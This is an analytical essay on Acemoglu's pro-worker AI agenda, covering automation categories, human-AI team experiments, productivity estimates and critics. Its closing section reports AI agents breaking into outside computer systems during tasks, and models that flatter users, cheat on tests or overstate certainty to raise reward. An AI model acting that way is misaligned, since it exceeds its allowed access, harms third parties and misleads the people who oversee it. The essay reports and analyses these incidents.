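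An example from Acemoglu and colleagues shows why better evidence is hard to find. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that gives cleaners advice and checks whether they have finished a job. Amazon Flex is an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what their designers intended. But they admit they don't know which design works better, or whether employers would find Empowerment Companion more profitable as a way to control workers. If three leading economists can't tell, a manager who chooses control may just be making a different guess about profit.

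### Competition between companies and with China

Several Chinese developers also want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described it as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was his company's main objective in AI. They work under a different tax system and government, and the Chinese state encourages fierce competition between new companies in the industries it supports. So companies don't need American taxes to make them pursue AGI, and they may not need a highly concentrated market either.

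It is less clear what China's example shows about ideology. The ideal would be odd to find in Hangzhou, where both companies are based, if it came purely from Silicon Valley's culture. But it could have spread between Chinese and American researchers, who read the same papers and in many cases studied at the same universities. Chinese companies may also have copied the goal because the American leaders seemed to be succeeding with it.

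Competition could explain the behaviour of both countries without any ideology. A chief executive who dislikes the idea of AGI might still pursue it for fear that a rival will get there first. Governments may have the same fear about each other, especially if they expect AGI to have military uses. In that case, changing one leader's beliefs would make little difference, because the leader would still face the same rivals.

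Firms that use AI face similar pressure from the foreign competition that Aghion and colleagues described. Lawrence Katz, another economist who commented on the 2020 tax paper, thinks this competition could make automation essential even when the savings are small.

But competition explains why no company stops pursuing AGI better than it explains why they all chose to pursue it. Companies could compete just as hard to build the best tools for nurses. They compete over AGI because they think whoever has it will gain an enormous advantage, and that is a belief about the technology, whether or not it counts as an ideology. An enforceable agreement between the main companies and countries would be a good test. If the companies no longer had to fear their rivals and still put AGI first, competition could not have been the main reason.

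### What does the market get wrong?

Joshua Gans makes a more basic objection in a response to the February paper, writing that economists should start by asking what the market fails to price. They concluded that fossil fuels were a problem because nobody paid for the pollution. He could not find an equally clear failure behind the case for pro-worker AI, which he also thinks is badly defined. He calls the paper's nine policies a "laundry list" and writes that none has "any obvious line to a cause".

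Gans is too hard on some of the proposals. Tax reform addresses the gap between taxes on labour and on software, and antitrust enforcement addresses market concentration. The study of workers' rents also identifies an unpriced cost of the kind he asks for. In the example of the $27 job, the worker loses $7 an hour, and the firm ignores this loss when it decides to buy the machine. Legal protection for workers' expertise might prevent some of these losses by making it harder for firms to train a program on their own employees' work. But Gans is right that other proposals, such as building AI expertise in government, don't correct any particular failure the paper describes.

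Ideology fits his test worst. Investors who put their own money into AGI and are wrong have made a bad investment, which is not in itself a market failure. It becomes one if it harms other people, such as workers who lose good jobs to machines that are barely cheaper. It could also become one if a few companies are so dominant that nobody with a better idea can compete. The policies that would help target the lost jobs or the lack of competition, and they would be worth having whatever the people in charge believed.

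## What AI should aim at instead

Policies against too much automation would achieve little if developers had nothing better to build. Acemoglu's fourth premise therefore holds only if some alternative works and leaves people better off. For the workplace, his alternative is pro-worker AI, which aims to let people do more, making their skills and expertise more valuable.

Acemoglu and colleagues define expertise as the know-how that a particular task requires. It earns good money only if people will pay for the task and few others can do it. American school crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both jobs involve preventing collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in three days, while controllers need years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A technology that made controllers' work easy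 enough for crossing guards to do could therefore cut controllers' pay without replacing any of them.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories, mostly with examples from electrical work.

| Category | Example | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: makes workers better at their existing tasks | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
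| Capital-augmenting: makes a machine better at its existing tasks | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating: gives workers' tasks to machines | Robot that installs cables | Often down for the workers it displaces, possibly up for others | Down |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert workers do tasks that experts did | Pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin | Up for newcomers, often down for the experts | Up or down |
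| New task-creating: requires expertise that nobody needed before | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up |

A tool that makes workers more productive doesn't necessarily raise their pay. Suppose a new cable stripper lets an electrician install twice as much cable in an hour. If the price per metre installed falls by 30%, the electrician earns 40% more per hour, but if it falls by 60%, the electrician earns 20% less. The outcome depends on how much more cabling customers want once it gets cheaper.

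How automation affects workers depends a lot on which task the machine takes over. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which save them time, but resisted AI, which might supply the stories that studios pay them for. Their resistance included a long strike in 2023.

Measuring blood oxygen used to take one person to draw blood, another to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The pulse oximeter let a medical technician do the job alone. That is good for the technician, but the others may lose work unless they can move on to harder cases.

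New tasks avoid this conflict because nobody was doing them before, so Acemoglu and his co-authors call only this category "unambiguously pro-worker". For example, American statistical agencies did not recognise data science as an occupation until 2018, but by 2024 it employed 246,000 people with median earnings of $113,000.

"Unambiguously" is still a bit strong. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid warehouse and delivery jobs requiring skills that were already common. New work may also go to people other than those who lost the old work. Since 1980 automation has mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while many of the new tasks have been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree.

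### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and a federal certificate. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools that would all help maintain aircraft and spacecraft but affect these workers very differently.

The Aviation Maintenance Automator has cameras, microphones and sensors on a hard hat, and gives the wearer instructions. It is meant to make the work so easy that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. Airlines would no longer have a reason to pay for years of training, so wages would fall even if airlines hired more mechanics. The developers hope to eventually replace the mechanics with robots.

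The Assistant is for trained mechanics. They upload photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and it recommends tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. With it, mechanics can handle rare faults that they couldn't before. But junior mechanics can also take on work that used to go to senior ones, so the Assistant partly closes the gap in expertise between them.

Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Spaceflight is growing quickly and hardly anyone does this work yet, so the retrained mechanics don't take anyone's job. It is the only one of the three tools that Acemoglu and his co-authors consider unequivocally pro-worker.

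That verdict depends as much on the space industry as on the software. In a shrinking industry, the same training tool would leave more mechanics competing for fewer jobs. Even in a growing one, today's trainees will eventually become the established experts, and a second version of Liftoff could bring them unwelcome competition. Acemoglu and his co-authors anticipate this but aren't very worried, since most people dislike competition in practice and pro-worker AI can't change that.

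They also recognise that the Automator would help some people. Fares might fall, and workers in worse-paid jobs could become mechanics. Ride-hailing apps similarly removed the need for taxi drivers to have expert knowledge of a city's streets. Many more people became drivers, while taxi drivers' and chauffeurs' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. Ride-hailing fails the pro-worker test even though it created a lot of work and customers liked it. Acemoglu and his co-authors concede in an endnote that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing.

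### Hard cases

Electricians and engineers can already send pictures of faulty equipment to Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant, which uses a language model to compare them with records of past problems and suggest what to try. The tool also drafts maintenance reports, which engineers reportedly finish in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues think it is likely to be pro-worker because it should let people take on harder jobs. But halving the time for a report is just labour augmentation, and they have no data on wages.

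Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office use an AI search tool called More Like This to find earlier inventions that resemble the one in a new application. An examiner picks a relevant document and asks for similar ones, including those that use different terminology. Searches that used to take hours now take seconds. If examiners use the extra time to compare inventions more thoroughly, their judgement becomes more valuable. If the office expects them to process more applications instead, the tool may only save labour. Classifying the tool therefore requires knowing how the office plans to use it, as well as how the software works.

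There are much better data on a tool for deaf couriers in China. Couriers often have to phone customers to get into a housing complex, which deaf couriers can't do without help. In mid-2022, one of China's two main food-delivery platforms gave them a tool that makes these calls for them. The courier chooses a standard message or writes one, perhaps asking for the door code, and a natural-sounding AI voice reads it to the customer.

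*Empowering Inclusive Work* (Chen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) compared deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers with couriers who had no disability, before and after the tool arrived. This removes the effect of anything that changed equally for both groups, such as the number of orders. Two of the researchers said in a Hoover Institution (2026) interview that, before the tool, couriers with hearing loss earned 10% less per hour and received over 30% more bad ratings, each of which carries a fine. They said the tool closed about a third of the pay gap, two thirds of the ratings gap and the entire gap in very late deliveries. Couriers with the most severe hearing loss gained most. Jamison (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Work for Americans with Disabilities*, gives different figures for the same study, with the pay gap falling from 8% to 3%, so the exact size of the effect is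 uncertain.

Acemoglu and his co-authors count this tool as pro-worker, but it doesn't create a new task. It handles phone calls, which are trivial for most couriers, so that deaf couriers can do a job other people already did. Of the five categories, it seems to combine automation and expertise-levelling. So a tool can be very good for workers even if it doesn't create new tasks, the only category that is supposed to be unambiguously good for them.

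The case also shows that companies will sometimes build such tools without encouragement. The platform made more money from its deaf couriers than before, and its rival soon introduced a similar tool. This supports Acemoglu's claim that a better alternative is possible, but not his claim that the market neglects it. Hoffman suggested that governments might have a larger role in helping people with rarer disabilities, where a tool would have too few users to be profitable.

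Empowerment Companion, the cleaners' assistant, is a less clear-cut example. Acemoglu and his co-authors call it potentially pro-worker but don't describe Amazon Flex, the delivery drivers' app, that way. This is because they believe the cleaners' tool is meant to give workers more autonomy and the drivers' app is meant to give them less.

Intention fits badly with a definition based on the value of expertise. The two products differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the worker, which the definition doesn't mention. An employer's intentions can also change after it buys the software, and workers may disagree about what counts as control. According to Sixth Tone's *How China's Deaf Delivery Riders Find a New Life in Gig Work* (2026), many people experience work run by algorithms as oppressive, but couriers with hearing disabilities feel they are finally being treated fairly.

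### Why help people instead of replacing them?

Acemoglu and colleagues make an argument about errors that supports partnership between humans and machines better than the differences between their intelligence do. Those differences don't by themselves make the two good partners, as the history of the power loom shows.

Older software followed fixed rules, which made it reliable at routine tasks and little use for anything else. Modern AI learns from examples and can adapt to new situations, so it can help with one-off decisions such as how to treat a cancer patient. But this also makes it harder to trust on its own. A system that advises people can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, while one that replaces them has to be right almost all the time. A stethoscope, for example, helps doctors make better diagnoses but leaves the choice of treatment to them.

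Suppose an AI system working alone would get one electrical job in ten wrong. An electrician who follows all its good advice and catches eight out of ten of its mistakes would get only one job in fifty wrong. So the system would be a valuable adviser even though it would be dangerous alone.

This works only if the electrician catches the AI's mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Experienced radiologists did better, but they were misled too. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists cases of the opposite mistake, in which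 people reject correct advice because they don't understand it, or interfere with work that the AI already does better.

The argument also assumes that AI will keep making mistakes that people can correct. If AI becomes reliable enough to work alone, employers will have less reason to pay for an expert to check it.

### Trials of human-AI teams

A team of a person and an AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this pattern on average across 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and found much the same pattern.

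They measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much results vary from person to person. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people working alone, which would put the average assisted person ahead of roughly 70% of unassisted people. But these human-AI teams scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The experiments also varied greatly, so neither average is a good guide to any particular job.

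An employer who can choose between a person, an AI system and a team of the two needs to compare the team with each of them working alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed data from six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the model alone. A hospital that compared the teams only with clinicians working without AI would conclude that the teams were a success.

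How well a team of a person and an AI performs depends heavily on which of them is stronger to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that in the 2024 data, teams beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. The AI helped the people a great deal, but they overruled it too often when it was right. As AI improves, it will be the stronger partner in more tasks, and teams like this will become harder to justify.

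AI can also slow experts down. In one trial, 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's.

Some teams of people and AI do outperform both people alone and AI alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites one such study, in which the teams judged the quality of medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy. Khosravi and Huo found the same advantage on a coding benchmark, although its designers had built it for collaboration. In a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, described in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), teams of employees with AI performed best, but the researchers only compared people with and without AI and did not test AI alone.

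How work is divided between people and AI seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when they didn't. This is encouraging for Acemoglu, who wants machines to do what they are good at and leave people to do the rest. But the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say only controlled trials could show what caused the better results.

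These experiments don't test the most important part of the case for pro-worker AI. They mostly measure how well people do an existing task over a short period, while Acemoglu's hopes depend on new tasks and on workers who learn as they go. A mechanic who does slightly worse than the AI on today's repairs might still learn enough from it to do a job that doesn't exist yet. The experiments do show that pairing a person with an AI system does not automatically combine the strengths of both.

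### Is expertise valuable only because it is scarce?

Gans objects to the definition of pro-worker AI. A pro-worker technology is supposed to give workers more capabilities and make those capabilities more valuable. But Gans points out that Autor, in his own research, describes expertise as a scarce capability, and when more people can do something, it usually becomes less valuable. Gans calls this a paradox, and isn't sure anyone should want expertise to rise in value.

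Gans thinks most people would say that labour-augmenting, expertise-levelling and new task-creating technologies are all good for workers. He finds it especially odd to leave expertise-levelling off that list, because levelling expertise is his job as a teacher. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Then schools taught everyone, and literacy stopped being special. Gans accepts that when a skill spreads, the experts can lose so much that workers' total income falls, much as an industry's total profits can fall when a monopoly gets competitors. But the same is true of education, and he has never heard anyone say that universal education was bad for workers.

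Demand explains part of the paradox. Expertise can become both more common and more valuable if customers' need for it grows faster than the number of experts, as the example of data science suggests. In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, Johnson defines pro-worker AI as AI used in a way that "increases the demand for human expertise".

Demand also matters for technologies that spread existing skills. In a group of 100 workers, for example, ten might be experts earning $50 an hour while the rest earn $20, for an average of $23. If a new tool lets 30 of the others do the experts' job and pay for that job falls to $35, the original experts lose 30% of their pay, but the average rises to $26. If customers want only a little more of the experts' work, just five others might move into the job, at $22 an hour, and the average would fall to $20.30. Even then, the workers would gain something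 as customers, because the service would be cheaper.

Acemoglu and his co-authors could also reply that they never called expertise-levelling bad. They call its effects ambiguous, and one of their nine policies would loosen licensing rules so that nurse practitioners with better tools could do some of the work now reserved for doctors. This is a fair reply, but it makes the "pro-worker" label less useful, because a government can't use the test to decide what to support if a technology can fail it and still deserve support.

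Another reply is that an AI tool may not give a worker what an education does. People who learn to read can take that skill to any employer, but if someone can repair an aircraft only while wearing the Automator's hard hat, they have no skill to take elsewhere, and their employer can replace them with anyone willing to wear it. On this view, the better tool is the one that leaves workers able to do more even after they stop using it. That standard would rank the Assistant above the Automator, as Acemoglu wants, without requiring anyone to keep expertise scarce.

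Acemoglu may have moved in this direction himself. In his July 2026 interview for Conversations with Tyler, he defined pro-worker AI as AI that lets workers do "new or more sophisticated things" by giving them information and expanding their expertise. He did not say the expertise had to become more valuable. Under that definition, a tool that helped nurses do some of a doctor's work would count as pro-worker, and so would universal education.

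The new wording does not address Gans's other complaint, that nobody can be sure in advance what a technology will do. Acemoglu and his co-authors are helping to develop one of the February paper's examples, an AI tool that would tell teachers what each pupil is struggling with. They hope that schools using it might want to hire more teachers. Gans likes the idea, but points out that the tool might instead allow more people to teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling.

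### AI for citizens

Acemoglu worries about AI's effect on people's freedom as well as their pay, and at work the two are connected. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a call-centre company in Colombia, has used AI to watch employees through cameras in their homes. The system logged people as "idle" if they stopped typing or moving the mouse, and sent managers screenshots if it detected them eating at their desks or looking at a phone. Managers who can watch staff this closely have less need to motivate them with good pay. Surveillance can therefore move money from workers to owners without making anyone much more productive.

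Governments can use similar tools on whole populations. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Acemoglu said that the Chinese Communist Party's wish to control people's political beliefs had made surveillance a much higher priority in China, and that Chinese surveillance and censorship tools were spreading around the world.

In democracies he is more concerned about social media. He told the Senate that in the 2010s companies used algorithms to keep people's attention by feeding them extreme or misleading content and exploiting their emotions. He thinks this has contributed to political polarisation and mental health problems, though he admits that much about its wider effects is unknown. These algorithms are not attempts at AGI, so companies would still have reason to use them if they gave up on AGI.

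Acemoglu's "pro-citizen" alternative is less developed than pro-worker AI. His main example is Taiwan, where AI tools have helped make government more transparent and let citizens contribute to policy. He gives no equivalent of the five categories, and it is hard to see how he could, because people who disagree about politics will often disagree about which information is misleading, whereas economists can at least measure wages.

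One of his suggestions avoids that problem because nobody would have to decide which posts were true. He told Cowen he would be much less worried if social media showed people only posts from the friends and outlets they had chosen, in chronological order. Cowen objected that printing presses had spread Marx and Lenin, with far worse consequences than social media has had, and that we still believe in a free press. Acemoglu replied that societies had adapted well to books by the late twentieth century, whereas an algorithm can find and exploit one person's weakness. He wants to protect what people say while regulating what companies do with it, and he accepts that he might change his mind in ten years if education and social norms catch up.

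## Is the goal an ideology or a realistic forecast?

The best reason to doubt Acemoglu's account of the AI laboratories is that machines may soon make people's skills unnecessary, which would make tools that build on those skills a poor investment. If machines can surpass people within a few years, the people trying to build such machines have read the evidence correctly, and it seems unfair to call them ideologues for acting on it.

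Suppose Liftoff, the imagined tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, would cost $100 million to develop and then earn $20 million a year, so that it took five years to pay for itself. If robots could do the work after three years, the developer would lose $40 million and the mechanics would have trained for a job that no longer existed. An investor who expected this would turn Liftoff down, even if they liked mechanics and had no interest in AGI. Three useful years might not justify developing a partnership between people and computers, although Licklider thought fifteen would.

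Acemoglu's third premise is that an ideal drives the laboratories further than profit or evidence would justify. An accurate forecast weakens that claim but doesn't refute it, because people can be right for poor reasons. OpenAI's founders had little evidence in 2015 that anyone could build AGI soon, and may have been lucky, as Lesseps perhaps was at Suez. But Lesseps had only one success, while AI's developers have had a decade of steadily better models, and luck seems a less likely explanation the longer that continues.

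Acemoglu can reply that AGI is still far off, or that people shouldn't build it even if they can. Until recently he relied mostly on the first reply and supported it with a calculation.

### How Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same resources. For AI, this gives:

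*productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving*

The first input comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks by whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time needed to do them. The tasks that met this threshold make up 19.9% of all tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy.

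Many of these tasks will not be worth automating. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, and found that only 23% of the work exposed to it would be cheaper to automate, mostly because the systems are expensive to set up. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks over the next ten years. Multiplying 19.9% by 23% gives about 4.6% of tasks.

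To estimate the cost saving, Acemoglu averages the results of two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that people with ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. The average is 27%, but it applies only to labour, which makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

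Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. The April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the maximum at 0.71%.

Acemoglu then lowers the estimated gain to about 0.53%, because both experiments involved tasks that AI can learn easily, with a clear measure of success to learn from. In a hard task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right decision depends on the circumstances and nobody has an objective score. He treats roughly a quarter of the affected work as hard and assumes that AI saves about a quarter as much on it as on easy work.

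This isn't a reassuring estimate in Acemoglu's framework, because it would make AI a so-so technology, the kind most likely to lower wages.

### What higher inputs would do

All three inputs come from research on AI much weaker than today's. Eloundou and colleagues rated what language models could do in early 2023. Svanberg and colleagues counted the cost of setting up a vision system for a particular task, whereas a company can now use one general model for hundreds of tasks. The workers in the two experiments had assistants that helped them through a task rather than agents that could finish it.

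The table changes one input at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The higher inputs are invented to show what the result depends on.

| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI is much cheaper to adopt | 19.9% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| AI can help with twice as many tasks | 39.8% | 80% | 14.4% | 4.6% |
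| AI saves twice as much on each task | 39.8% | 80% | 28.8% | 9.2% |

Together, these changes make the gain about fourteen times larger, and none of them requires AGI. The share of exposed tasks worth automating has the most room to rise and is also the input least connected to language models.

There is still a limit. If AI did all the work on Acemoglu's original list of exposed tasks for nothing, it would save 53.5% of the cost of 19.9% of the economy, a gain of less than 11%. To go much further, AI would have to do many more kinds of work, including physical work. That supports something Acemoglu told Fortune in June 2026, that for really huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". (Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable further down the table.)

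Economists have reached very different results with the same formula, almost entirely because they used different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published the same year. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about as much as Acemoglu expected AI to add in ten years.

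A higher estimate wouldn't necessarily be better for workers. In the last row of the table, AI affects about 32% of tasks. If machines took over half of these and people did the rest with AI's help, people in the earlier example would do 44 of 100 tasks instead of 60. Even with a 9.2% rise in output per worker, their average pay would fall from $60 an hour to about $48. New tasks or extra investment could make up the difference.

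The formula also leaves out AI's effect on science. The critique *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses this effect in one sentence, although it could matter more than everything he counts. It argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries by using large amounts of computing power. An increase from 1% to 2% a year, for example, would add about 10% to productivity over a decade, roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate. He thought scientific breakthroughs on that scale were unlikely within ten years. That was a reasonable guess in 2024, but it is now the weakest part of his paper.

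### Productivity and jobs in 2026

Acemoglu had hardly changed his estimate by the summer of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June Acemoglu expected a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1% to 1.5% higher. In his July essay, which 虎嗅网 translated, Acemoglu wrote that AI might fully replace less than 5% of work in ten years. He thinks companies have to solve a "last mile" problem before a capable model can take over a whole job, and points out that electricity took decades to change how factories worked.

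He also wrote that AI's progress had not yet appeared in the productivity statistics, and recalled the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see computers everywhere except in those statistics. But American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, less than ten years later.

The national figures are a poor test because productivity growth often varies by a percentage point or more from one year to the next. Nobody could detect an extra 0.07% a year, and even Aghion and Bunel's figure would take several years to stand out. The lack of a visible boom counts against people who expected one by now, but it can't show whether AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over the decade or by 5%.

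Studies of tasks and companies are more useful, but they conflict. In his World Bank slides, Acemoglu lists large gains for people using AI in programming, writing, customer service and consulting, but calls the overall results mixed. He cites Challapally and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return from generative AI. That figure relied heavily on interviews and reflects the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents companies are adopting now.

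Employment has not collapsed. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that customer service employment had barely changed. Customer service is a good test because companies have been using language models there for years.

Total employment figures can hide losses among new workers, though. Acemoglu calls Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing AI's potential to destroy jobs. In the first version of their study, in August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records from the company ADP and found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations were doing fine. Companies can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, so job losses would probably appear first among young workers.

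### What AI can do in late 2026

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its measured effect on the economy. In November 2026, one of many proofs produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

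The best models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jarred Sumner described a much larger job in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote a program of about 535,000 lines in another programming language in 11 days.

In November OpenAI published figures on its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of new models but only 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

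These results contradict some of what Acemoglu has said. He wrote in a 2021 Washington Post article that AI's abilities did not involve "anything close to true reasoning", but that description doesn't fit a system that proves famous conjectures. In June 2026 he still argued that models can't make non-obvious connections between distant fields, but hard proofs often depend on such connections. The results also weaken his argument that machine intelligence is too different from human intelligence to imitate it well, because AI has produced the kind of proofs mathematicians produce, even if it may reason nothing like them.

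The people Acemoglu calls ideological have forecast AI's abilities better than he has. In 2023 he said that AGI, by which he meant machines that match people in all mental tasks, was not feasible within several decades. Nobody has built such a machine, so his statement has not yet been proven false, but he can no longer rely on it.

Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks has held up better. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is extraordinarily hard for people, but it is closer to an easy task in his sense, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can often check it. Developers can also check much of their software by running tests. A manager deciding whom to promote has no such test. So AI could be better at mathematics than any living mathematician and still be unreliable at ordinary office work.

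OpenAI's figures partly fit this picture. Its staff know how to use AI about as well as anyone, yet their agents failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks. But the success rate doubled in seven months, even though research at an AI company includes plenty of work without a simple score. Hard tasks seem to be slowing AI's progress, but nothing so far suggests they will stop it.

The other claim that holds up is that adoption will be slow. A hospital can't reorganise its wards the week a better model comes out, and patients, insurers and regulators all have to accept the change. The delay protects workers for a while. It also means that even if the laboratories are right about AGI's arrival, they could be wrong about how soon it would transform the economy.

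### Critics of Acemoglu's scepticism

In his 2021 article, Acemoglu also told readers to stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence" and to worry about the harm AI was already doing. Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that one danger doesn't rule out the other. Climate change already contributes to wildfires, for example, but that doesn't mean it can't cause famine in 2100.

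Alexander also questioned Acemoglu's claims about present harm. Acemoglu had written that companies which adopted AI reduced their hiring, but the study he cited, which was his own, found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander agreed that AI surveillance in China was real and terrible, but pointed out that electricity helps run police states too. He thinks superintelligence would be a different kind of problem, because it would be a new actor with its own goals rather than a tool that makes bad people more efficient.

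Alexander was right about the logic, and Acemoglu has since mostly come to agree with him. In an autumn 2026 article, Acemoglu calls preventing rogue superintelligence "the more urgent challenge" and says that AI's wider effects on society also matter. But Alexander's objection doesn't address the claim about AI's direction. Someone can fear superintelligence and also think that companies are automating too many jobs, and have similar reasons in both cases to want a different goal.

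The Economist attacked Acemoglu more broadly in August 2026, in an article headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". According to Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), a defence from the left, the magazine considered his arguments about AI too pessimistic to be credible. It also quoted an anonymous economist who accused him of building models to promote failed populist policies. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*, Acemoglu complains of character assassination. The anonymous remark deserves little weight, because an author's motives don't determine whether a model is good.

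Much of the article concerned Acemoglu's research on institutions, and its criticism there is more serious. Maia Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, takes his side in the dispute but agrees with the magazine about the 2001 paper that made him well known. That paper used death rates among European settlers to argue that good institutions make countries rich. Many of the rates were guesses that used figures for soldiers or bishops in place of settlers in general, and Mindel thinks the critics of the data have the better case. This is a reason to check Acemoglu's numbers carefully, but his estimate for AI does not depend on the settler death rates.

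The charge of pessimism points to a tension between Acemoglu's forecast that AI will do little for productivity and his worry that it will do great damage to workers. So-so technologies resolve part of this tension, because they can harm the workers they displace without enriching anyone much. But if AI takes over only 5% of tasks in ten years, it can't cause the mass unemployment he sometimes describes, with half the population out of work. Those warnings apply only if his forecast is wrong. He seems to accept this, since Lichtenberg reports that he thinks big companies should hope he is right about AI's limited usefulness.

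The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers a more sympathetic version of the case for gradual change. He and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan (2026) defends this view in *What will be left for us to work on?*, but allows that something could break the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he thinks no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

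This supports Acemoglu's view that there is time for tools that build on human skill. But the condition matters more now than when Narayanan spoke in July. AI isn't yet running OpenAI's research, though if the success rate of OpenAI's agents keeps rising as it did between March and October, the exception may soon become normal.

### Distorted intelligence

Acemoglu suggested in a September 2026 article that the laboratories may be wrong about what they are building. In the article, which Social Europe republished as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he responded to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems while pursuing tasks. He thinks these incidents may be signs of "distorted intelligence", whereas many people took them as signs that AI was becoming too powerful to control.

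His explanation begins with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for scoring well on some measure, such as users' approval or the number of tasks it completes. No such measure captures exactly what people want, so a model can raise its score by flattering users, cheating on a test or sounding certain when it is wrong. Anthropic's own analysis partly supports this, since the company blamed its incidents on a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

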